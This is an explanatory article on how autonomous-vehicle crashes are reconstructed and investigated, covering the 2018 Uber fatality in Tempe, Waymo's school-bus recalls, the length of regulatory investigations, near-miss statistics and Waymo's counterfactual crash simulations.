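On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat at the wheel as safety driver.

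The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in unusual detail. The main source is its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Investigators start a reconstruction by putting all the records on one clock. A car's recorder, a dashboard camera and a phone each keep their own time, so investigators find an event that appears in several records, usually the impact, and count backwards and forwards from it. Small errors remain. In an ordinary event data recorder, the samples from before the crash aren't synchronised with those from during it. A sample labelled "one second before" can come from any moment in the last 1.1 seconds before the crash, during which a car at 44 mph travels 71 feet. Uber's log was much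 more precise, but a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the software had started to slow the car before the employee took the wheel.

Investigators next work out where everyone was. Uber's SUV located itself by matching its lidar readings to a detailed map of the route, and it also logged Herzberg's position. Both bicycle tyres left marks on the SUV's bumper, so the bicycle must have been side-on at impact. The SUV came to rest 189 feet further up the road.

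The logged speeds must also agree with the vehicle's positions. Adding up the speeds over the last 3.9 seconds before impact gives a distance of about 249 feet, while the NTSB put the SUV about 243 feet from the point of impact at the start of that period. The SUV covered six feet in less than a tenth of a second, so the figures agree about as closely as the rounding in the published times allows.

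Without a log, investigators have to calculate speed from the marks and the resting positions. A car that brakes to a stop at a constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ must have started at

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

Police tested the SUV's brakes on the same road and measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g. If they had known only this and the 189 feet the car travelled after impact, and had assumed full braking from the moment of impact, they would have calculated that it hit Herzberg at 72 mph, almost double the logged speed of 39 mph. The error would have come from the braking assumption, because the employee started to brake 0.7 seconds after the impact and the distances imply that she used only about a third of the available force.

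Momentum offers another check, because the total is the same just before and just after an impact:

$$m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 = m_1 v_1' + m_2 v_2'$$

This works well when two cars collide, since both change speed a lot, but it is much less useful when a car hits a pedestrian. If the SUV weighed 2,400 kg, and Herzberg and her bicycle 90 kg (both rough guesses), the impact would have slowed the SUV from 39 mph to about 37.6. The logged speed 0.7 seconds later was 37 mph, which is consistent with that estimate, but the SUV would have lost a similar 3% or 4% of its speed at almost any impact speed.

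The same calculation explains how an ordinary recorder can miss a pedestrian's death. The Volvo's airbag module registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost 7 mph within a second, and this impact slowed it by far less. No airbag deployed. The module tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the impact, but only because the car moved as if it were running off the road. The NTSB attributes those movements to the car's second contact with Herzberg.

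Investigators should give a range as well as a single figure. Speed depends on the square root of the deceleration, so a 10% error in the braking force causes an error of about 5% in the speed. Matching independent records narrow the range. The NTSB compared Uber's log with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules and found that their records of the car's motion matched.

Those modules held no data on what Uber's software had detected. For that, investigators relied on a data summary and a playback that Uber supplied, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The group that wrote the report included Uber's chief of staff for self-driving. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and much of the log was damaging to the company, but no one independently checked this part of the record.

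The dashboard video was misleading at first. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes, and the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that it would have been difficult to avoid. But NTSB investigators who visited the street at the same hour found it much brighter than the footage suggested. Police then placed an officer with a bicycle, in similar dark clothes, along Herzberg's likely path, and a second officer spotted the first from 637 feet away. The second officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might not have noticed Herzberg from that far away, but the test still shows that the camera caused most of the darkness in the video. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

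### What Uber's software detected

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The first label came from the radar and the others from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
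| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane, so the software plans to steer around it to the right |
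| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path, so the software declares an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The employee takes the wheel, which switches the software off |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right. Her successive positions would have been enough to predict that she was about to enter the SUV's lane, but the software discarded them every time it changed her label. With only one position left, it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. Whenever a label lasted long enough for it to predict movement, it predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in front of the SUV. The plan to steer right failed within 0.3 seconds because she was walking that way.

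The table shows a slight loss of speed because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not reacting to her.

It is less clear why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB connects this to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but didn't assign them the goal of crossing the road. The first would be a classification fault and the second a prediction fault, which engineers would repair differently. The log contains the labels, but the published timeline doesn't include the reasons for them.

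The situation was ordinary for a rare failure. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers reported meeting people who crossed mid-block. The company used moving dummies to train its drivers for such crossings, but the software's designers had made no provision for them.

### Why the car didn't brake

Uber had limited its software's emergency braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), which could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognised the danger.

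If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software first waited one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The employee could take over during this time, but no alarm sounded when the wait began. If a collision was still likely after that second, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

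Uber said it was worried about false alarms. Software that often mistakes shadows for people will keep braking hard, which is dangerous for the cars behind. But Uber's solution left emergencies almost entirely to the person at the wheel.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and let braking force build up four times as fast.

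### Finding the module that failed

Once a timeline shows that the car's output was wrong, engineers use a log replay to find which part of the software to repair. They feed the recorded sensor data back into the software while other road users repeat their recorded movements. They first run the version that was in the car to check that it reproduces the logged behaviour. If it doesn't, something is missing from the log, or the timing of the computations has changed.

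Engineers then look for the first stage whose output differs from what was there. For comparison, people label the recording by hand, marking the pedestrian in every frame. To test a later stage separately, engineers can replace its faulty input with the correct one. For the Tempe crash, they could have given the prediction software an unchanging "pedestrian" label. If it then predicted that Herzberg would cross, the main fault was in classification. If it still predicted that she would stand still, prediction needed repair as well.

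Uber's design suggests that the first result was more likely. The software had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian would cross there, but it could predict a crossing from her speed if her label stayed the same. It might also have predicted her path with the wrong labels if it had kept her earlier positions each time the label changed. There may therefore be no single module that failed, because the classification was unstable and the prediction software had no protection against that.

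Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, using Herzberg's recorded positions. By its account, the new version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber. The simulation also tested all of the software changes together, so it doesn't show which ones prevented the collision. Replaying recorded data also becomes less reliable once the new software brakes, because the car is no longer where it was when its sensors recorded the data.

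### Causes beyond the software

The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but its records showed no activity. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the drive. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

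The NTSB also blamed Uber for making this kind of inattention likely. People are very bad at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and they get worse as the system improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one, who now also had to log unusual events on the tablet. Supervisors rarely checked the footage from the inside cameras, although the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 employees breaking the phone rules. The company had no safety department or safety plan.

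Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The road design may have contributed too, because a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to where she crossed, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

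In the Tempe crash, a recorder that noted only who was in control at the moment of impact would have shown a human, because the employee touched the wheel 0.02 seconds earlier. The fuller log corrects that mistake and gives the order of the changing labels, the discarded positions and the suppressed braking to within a few tenths of a second. But the order of events can't show which of them mattered. One nearby streetlight was out that night and the bicycle had no side reflectors, and both facts preceded the impact, as did the employee's phone use. The NTSB put the employee's distraction first because it judged that an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. No log can record that, because it concerns what would have happened if the employee had been paying attention.

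## Why is learning from crashes slow?

The NTSB finished its report on the Tempe crash 20 months after Elaine Herzberg died. A company that holds the car's logs can change its software much sooner, but it then has to find out whether the change worked. For a very rare failure, this can take longer than the software stays in use.

To fix a failure and show that the fix works, a company must wait for the failure to happen, gather evidence, find the fault, change the software, test the change, and watch the fleet to see whether the failure recurs. The dates of these steps are known unusually precisely for Waymo's problems with school buses, because the company had to report most of them to NHTSA.

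### Eight weeks to a repair

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

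The dates of the repair come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Part of the delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first known event | August 20 to September 22, 2025 | 33 days |
| Gathering evidence, finding the fault and writing the repair | September 22 to October 30 | 38 days |
| Final testing | October 30 to November 5 | 6 days |
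| Updating every car | November 5 to November 17 | 12 days |
| Seeing whether it worked | From November 17 | Over a year, unfinished |

Waymo fixed the problem quickly partly because it happened often. The company's monitoring caught the first known case, and by October its engineers could see that the cars were passing buses more often than before, though no car had hit anyone.

Outside investigators started later. On September 22, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. (This may be the first pass on Waymo's list, which has the same date.) NHTSA learned of it from the news and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very probably done something similar before.

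Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars improperly passing school buses by November 20, or about 1.5 a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply. A district spokesperson said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo refused. On December 10, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars, all of which already had the repair. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault.

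### A year without an answer

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

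The November repair probably couldn't have prevented what happened in January. It stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to wait, but in January the car did wait, until a person gave it wrong information.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin's total had reached 24 by the middle of that month. The NTSB later began looking into another pass on March 25. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the day the last car received the update.

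The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair doesn't prove that it failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair. NHTSA then had up to a year to collect later incidents, from a larger fleet and with many more people watching for them. Even if the repair had halved the chance that a car would pass a stopped school bus, most of the incidents could still have come afterward. In December 2025, the agency asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, the figure needed to settle the question. The agency's public summary of the inquiry includes neither that figure nor a count of incidents.

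Austin's numbers are ambiguous too. The district recorded another five passes between November 20 and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight. Even if the repair had changed nothing, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Some passes may have been unrelated to the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any before August 20 must have had another cause.

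Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). If citations are a fair guide to illegal passes, this is much better evidence of improvement, because at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded around 30 in the school weeks since then. It still wouldn't show which of Waymo's changes was responsible.

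### How long investigations take

The table includes driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars, because the same two agencies investigate both.

| Subject | Agency | Start | Result or latest stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe | NTSB | Crash, March 18, 2018 | Final report, November 2019 | 20 months |
| Tesla Autopilot | NHTSA | Opened August 13, 2021 | Closed April 2024, after a recall | 32 months |
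| Two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode | NTSB | Crashes, February 24 and March 3, 2024 | Final report, March 31, 2026 | 25 months |
| Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | NHTSA | Opened 2024 | Upgraded to a deeper analysis, March 2026 | Over a year, unfinished at that point |
| Tesla Smart Summon (remote-controlled parking) | NHTSA | Opened January 2025 | Closed April 2026 | 15 months |
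| Waymo and school buses | NHTSA | Opened October 17, 2025 | Replaced by the inquiry into the repair, November 6, 2026 | Open after 13 months |
| Waymo and school buses in Austin | NTSB | Opened January 23, 2026 | Preliminary report, March 3, 2026 | Still open in September 2026 |
| Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica | NTSB | Crash, January 23, 2026 | Collecting evidence | Still open in September 2026 |

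Closing an investigation doesn't always settle whether the software is safe. NHTSA closed its Autopilot case because Tesla had recalled the software, and on the same day opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. In *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*, Hawkins reports that Tesla cars had at least 20 more crashes after the recall. During the Smart Summon case, Tesla updated the software six times, so NHTSA finished with a different version from the one it had started investigating. Electrek quoted the agency's warning that it had closed the case without ruling out a defect.

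### One crash at a time

Each of these investigations needs specialists to work through individual events. For every school-bus incident, including those with no collision, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it. Waymo also had to provide any video of the remote assistant's involvement, a synchronised rendering of the paths the software had planned and predicted, and an explanation of the software's decision. Such detail is reasonable for a few dozen incidents. But a fleet that did 1% of American driving at Waymo's present injury-crash rate would have about 22,000 injury crashes a year.

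Companies also learn mainly from their own crashes, because rivals can keep their written accounts of crashes confidential, as Tesla did with its robotaxis. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) mentions a report that disclosed little except that the car had crashed during a right turn, which isn't enough for another company to use in testing its own cars.

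Companies have a legitimate reason to keep crash details secret, since a detailed account can reveal how their software works. But this secrecy puts other people at risk. Suppose five fleets all make the same fatal mistake, each about once in 100 million miles. If all five companies fixed it after the first death, one person would die, rather than the five who would die if each company had to wait for its own crash. Recall reports help a little. Waymo's recall report briefly describes how a rule about blocking buses went wrong, so a competitor with a similar rule could check its own. But the public report doesn't include the recordings a competitor would need to rerun the event.

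A repair for one failure may also not prevent similar ones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active roadworks. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Such incidents led to California's freeway ban in November, and Waymo issued another recall for cars that enter closed lanes. That repair was unfinished when The Straits Times published *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

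Tesla has had the same difficulty with cameras that can't see properly in glare or fog. An update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes NHTSA was examining, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

### How long must a fleet stay quiet?

Suppose a failure happens on average once every $G$ miles, and the company releases a repair that does nothing. The chance of seeing no failure in the next $n$ miles is $e^{-n/G}$, by the Poisson formula used earlier for clean records. This chance falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches about $3G$. The table assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does.

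| Average gap between failures (miles) | Chance of three quiet months after a useless repair | Quiet time needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Almost zero | 5 days |
| 10 million | 0.6% | 7.5 weeks |
| 100 million | 59% | 17 months |
| 1 billion | 95% | 14 years |

If a failure happens once in 100 million miles, an engineer might start by thinking that a repair is as likely to have fixed it completely as to have done nothing. After three months without a recurrence, she should raise the chance that the repair worked from 50% to only 63%. By then the company has probably released new software, and she would have to assume that it hasn't brought the fault back.

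She also wouldn't know the average gap between failures. If a failure has happened once in 271 million miles, the 95% Poisson interval for the average gap runs from about 50 million miles to more than 10 billion, so she might have to wait anywhere from nine months to over a century.

With a larger fleet, engineers can find out sooner whether a repair worked. A fleet that did 1% of American driving would cover 300 million miles in just over three days, but if the repair had failed, about three people would die in that time.

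### Learning from near misses

Driverless fleets can learn before anyone dies, because their cars can log every near miss, in which a car nearly hits someone or does something dangerous without crashing. Waymo found and fixed its school-bus fault using only near misses. According to Waymo, human drivers passed Austin's school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Hardly any of those drivers would have reported it.

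Shared software also lets a company send one repair to every car, which Waymo did in 12 days. Repairs can take longer to reach privately owned cars. In January 2026, two years after Tesla's Autopilot recall, about 24,000 of the two million recalled cars still lacked the repair, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Companies can also act before they have a repair. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on fast roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits across the fleet by April 20, 2026, while engineers were still working on the software. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that nobody needs to wait one or two years for the NTSB before discussing whether Waymo should have kept driving at school times when it had video of its cars breaking the law.

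Researchers are less certain how well near misses predict deaths. The idea that they predict serious accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who claimed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The evidence for driving is better. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo et al., 2010) used recordings from 100 cars in everyday use and found that crashes and near crashes tended to rise and fall together. But the recordings contained only about 70 crashes, most of them minor, so they can't show whether deaths also rise and fall with near crashes.

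A total count of near misses can easily mislead, because some kinds are far more dangerous than others. If near misses of type $i$ happen at a rate $n_i$ and a fraction $p_i$ of them would end in a death, the death rate from these events is

$$\lambda = \sum_i n_i p_i$$

Suppose a fleet has 990 close calls in car parks for every 10 illegal passes of a school bus. One in 10 million of the car-park events would kill someone, compared with one in 10,000 of the illegal passes. If the company halves the car-park events, the total number of events falls by almost half, but the expected number of deaths falls by less than 5%. The company needs to know $p_i$, the fraction of each type of event that would be fatal, to decide which events to work on. Estimating these fractions requires either data from actual deaths or a simulation that reproduces the probability of death accurately.

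Near misses are most informative when only luck separates them from a death. Illegally passing a school bus comes close, because the car makes the same mistake whether or not a child steps out, although it might still brake for the child. Other fatal failures may produce no warning, as when a car mistakes the crouching man for debris but happens to pass beside him. An automatic search for illegal passes could also miss the January pass in Austin, because Waymo's log would contain a human's answer that the bus's signals were off, even though video from the scene showed the stop arms extended.

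## Would another driver have avoided the crash?

The NTSB had to judge whether an attentive driver would have avoided hitting Elaine Herzberg. Driverless-car companies now try to answer such questions with counterfactual simulation, which means simulating a reconstructed event with one thing changed to estimate what would have happened. In the industry's most common kind, they replace one of the drivers in a crash with a company's software or a model of a human driver.

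### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

An early example is Waymo's study *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). It simulated the company's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb that overlaps with Waymo's taxi service area.

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. The authorities had useful records for 92, and the researchers excluded one of those because the road had since changed too much. They considered only the first two road users to collide in each crash, which gave them 166 candidates for replacement. They excluded 56 because Waymo's software can't stand in for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, lorry drivers or, in two cases, drivers of cars with trailers. They excluded another 19 because Waymo had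 no suitable map or the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and similar evidence, without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the work was for.

The researchers used "initiator" for a driver who made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and "responder" for a driver who had to react to someone else's. These labels don't assign legal fault. The researchers replaced the 52 initiators and 39 responders one at a time.

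It is hard to substitute a new driver fairly. Suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when someone turned across his path. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it took control half a mile before the junction, it would arrive about 12 seconds later than he did. The other car would be gone by then, and the software would have avoided the crash without having to react to anything.

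To prevent this, the researchers worked out where the two vehicles would have met if neither driver had tried to avoid the other. They then had the Waymo car drive at its own normal speed, timed to reach that point at the same time as the other vehicle. They started it far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle.

The other road user followed a fixed path and did not react, even if the real person had braked or swerved. The researchers considered this a cautious assumption, because people often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result, though no case was a miss in one run and a crash in another.

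| Type of crash | Initiators replaced | Crashes avoided | Responders replaced | Crashes avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 36 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Head-on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 52 | 52 | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

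As a responder, the software avoided 32 of the crashes (82%). In 20 of those, it never had to brake harder than 0.5 g or steer sharply, because it had slowed down or given way early enough. The four crashes that it only made less severe all involved someone turning left in front of it at the last moment. In the best of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three crashes that were unchanged, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo.

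By Waymo's own figures, its road record since then looks broadly similar, with a large improvement at intersections and a much smaller one in rear-end collisions. This is some evidence that the simulations gave a realistic picture of which crashes the software can avoid.

The exact percentages are less reliable. The software dates from February 2021, all the researchers worked for Waymo, and each crash had only one reconstruction. Some of the misses were so narrow that correcting a small error in the reconstructed speed or position could turn them into crashes. If the 39 responders are treated as a sample of future cases, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 67% to 91%.

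The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, because police reports rarely describe it. They included buildings and trees that could block the car's view, but generally not a van or a queue of cars. The software may have scored perfectly with pedestrians partly because the simulations had few vehicles for them to step out from behind.

### Better than which human?

The perfect score in the initiator role is almost guaranteed by how the crashes were selected. If drivers at a junction run the red light once in every 10,000 approaches, and one of them kills someone, a randomly chosen human in that driver's place would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of running the light too. Ordinary people would therefore score 99.99% on this test. The original drivers are in the data because they made a fatal mistake, which nearly any other driver would have avoided.

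The same problem affects the responders, though less strongly. When someone turns across traffic and the oncoming driver brakes in time, there is no fatal crash to reconstruct, so the 39 responders were probably less attentive or less lucky than most drivers in their position. The study also includes only crashes that human drivers had. Software can fail in ways that people don't, as Cruise's did when it drove off with a woman under the car, and no set of human crashes would test for that. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

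A more demanding test compares the software with a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo's model of such a driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the software and NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The software did better in all 16, while NIEON still crashed in six, though less severely than the original driver in five of them.

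These are probably the 16 responder cases from Chandler in which the software had to brake or steer hard (12) or crashed at a lower speed (four). If so, the software avoided 12 of the crashes and the model human avoided 10. SAE International published the paper in 2026, but a version existed by 2022, so it isn't evidence about Waymo's present software.

On these figures, a human who was merely sober and attentive would have achieved nine-tenths of the software's benefit. The software still left only 7% of the risk, less than half the 16% that the human would have left. The comparison is also generous to humans, since nobody watches the road all the time, and even an attentive driver may be looking at the wrong part of it.

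### How fast does an attentive driver react?

Any model of a human driver needs a response time, but a single number works badly. A driver who sees a child run out will brake almost at once, but the same driver may take several seconds to realize that the car in front is gradually slowing down. Waymo therefore measures response time from the first surprising sign to the moment the driver begins to brake or steer. This time depends on the "ramp-up time" $R$, which is how long the danger takes to become unmistakable after that first sign.

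According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the researchers fitted a straight line to the responses of human drivers whose eyes were on the road when a conflict began:

$$T = a + bR$$

With invented values of 0.5 seconds for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, a driver responds after 0.66 seconds to a child who becomes an obvious danger within 0.2 seconds. The driver responds after 2.1 seconds to a car whose slowing takes two seconds to become obvious.

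Real drivers are scattered around this line. Waymo can change $a$ to make its model resemble quicker or slower drivers, which makes the test for its software harder or easier. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), once the model responds, it increases its braking at a steady rate up to a maximum, and it can also steer.

UN Regulation No. 157, the motorway lane-keeping rule, uses a hypothetical "competent and careful" human driver to decide which collisions an automated car should be able to prevent. When another vehicle cuts in, the driver's reaction time starts once that vehicle has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds.

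Fixed thresholds like these are easy for a regulator to check, but the UN's model does nothing until a neighbouring car has drifted past one, while a good driver may ease off the accelerator as soon as the car starts to drift. The regulation also offers an alternative model that begins to brake gently as the gap becomes uncomfortably small, so it contains two different descriptions of what a careful driver does before an emergency.

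Researchers are still working on more realistic models of human drivers. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies a theory in which people choose actions they expect to keep them out of surprising situations. Waymo employed four of the paper's seven authors and paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology, so the company has a large role in setting the human standard its cars have to exceed.

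### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car, on the side away from the Waymo, and ran across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

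The NTSB has not given an impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put it at under 6 mph and said that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its software's safety benefit.

A short calculation shows what the claim involves. Suppose that the Waymo braked at a constant $a = 7$ m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To slow from $v_0 = 7.60$ m/s (17 mph) to $v_1 = 2.68$ m/s (6 mph), it needed a distance of

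$$d = \frac{v_0^2 - v_1^2}{2a} = \frac{7.60^2 - 2.68^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 3.6 \text{ m}$$

A driver in the same place at the same speed who starts to brake $\tau$ seconds later uses up $v_0\tau$ of that distance first, and hits the girl at

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2a(d - v_0\tau)}$$

If the delay is 0.3 seconds, the car covers 2.3 metres before it starts to slow, which leaves 1.3 metres for braking, and it hits the girl at 14 mph. If the delay is 0.5 seconds, the car would cover 3.8 metres before braking, so it hits her at the full 17 mph.

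Waymo's 14 mph figure therefore implies that an attentive human would have braked about 0.3 seconds later than its software did, which is easy to believe. But the estimated impact speed is very sensitive to this delay. A delay of 0.2 seconds would give 12 mph, and 0.4 seconds would give 16 mph. The estimate also depends on how hard the car brakes. The delay that produces 14 mph is 0.42 seconds at 5 m/s² and 0.23 seconds at 9 m/s².

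The UN models a competent and careful driver as taking 1.15 seconds to start braking. Such a driver would have hit the girl at 17 mph unless Waymo's car took more than two-thirds of a second to react. However, the UN designed this model for motorways, not for streets with children.

Outsiders can't check the simulation because Waymo has not published its inputs, and peer review of a model doesn't cover every later use of it. NHTSA asked for the company's simulations and analyses of the crash, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

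### Would a careful driver have been doing 17 mph?

Waymo's comparison concerns how a human would have reacted once the girl appeared. Many people would say that a careful driver's main advantage comes before that. When passing a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time, such a driver expects a child to run out and slows down in advance.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school and young pedestrians. The agency also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A human driver would probably have slowed down for any of these.

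The table applies the same calculation to different approach speeds. It assumes that each car is in the same place when the girl comes into view and brakes at 7 m/s². The results depend slightly on the Waymo car's reaction time, which isn't public, so the table covers reaction times up to half a second.

| Driver | Speed when she appears (mph) | Starts braking later than Waymo's car did by (seconds) | Impact speed (mph) |
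|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as it happened | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Attentive human | 17 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Slower human | 17 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Attentive human at the speed limit | 25 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Attentive human, slightly slower than Waymo | 15 | 0.3 | 9 to 11 |
| Attentive human, much slower than Waymo | 10 | 0.3 | Stops in time |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 | 0 | Stops in time |

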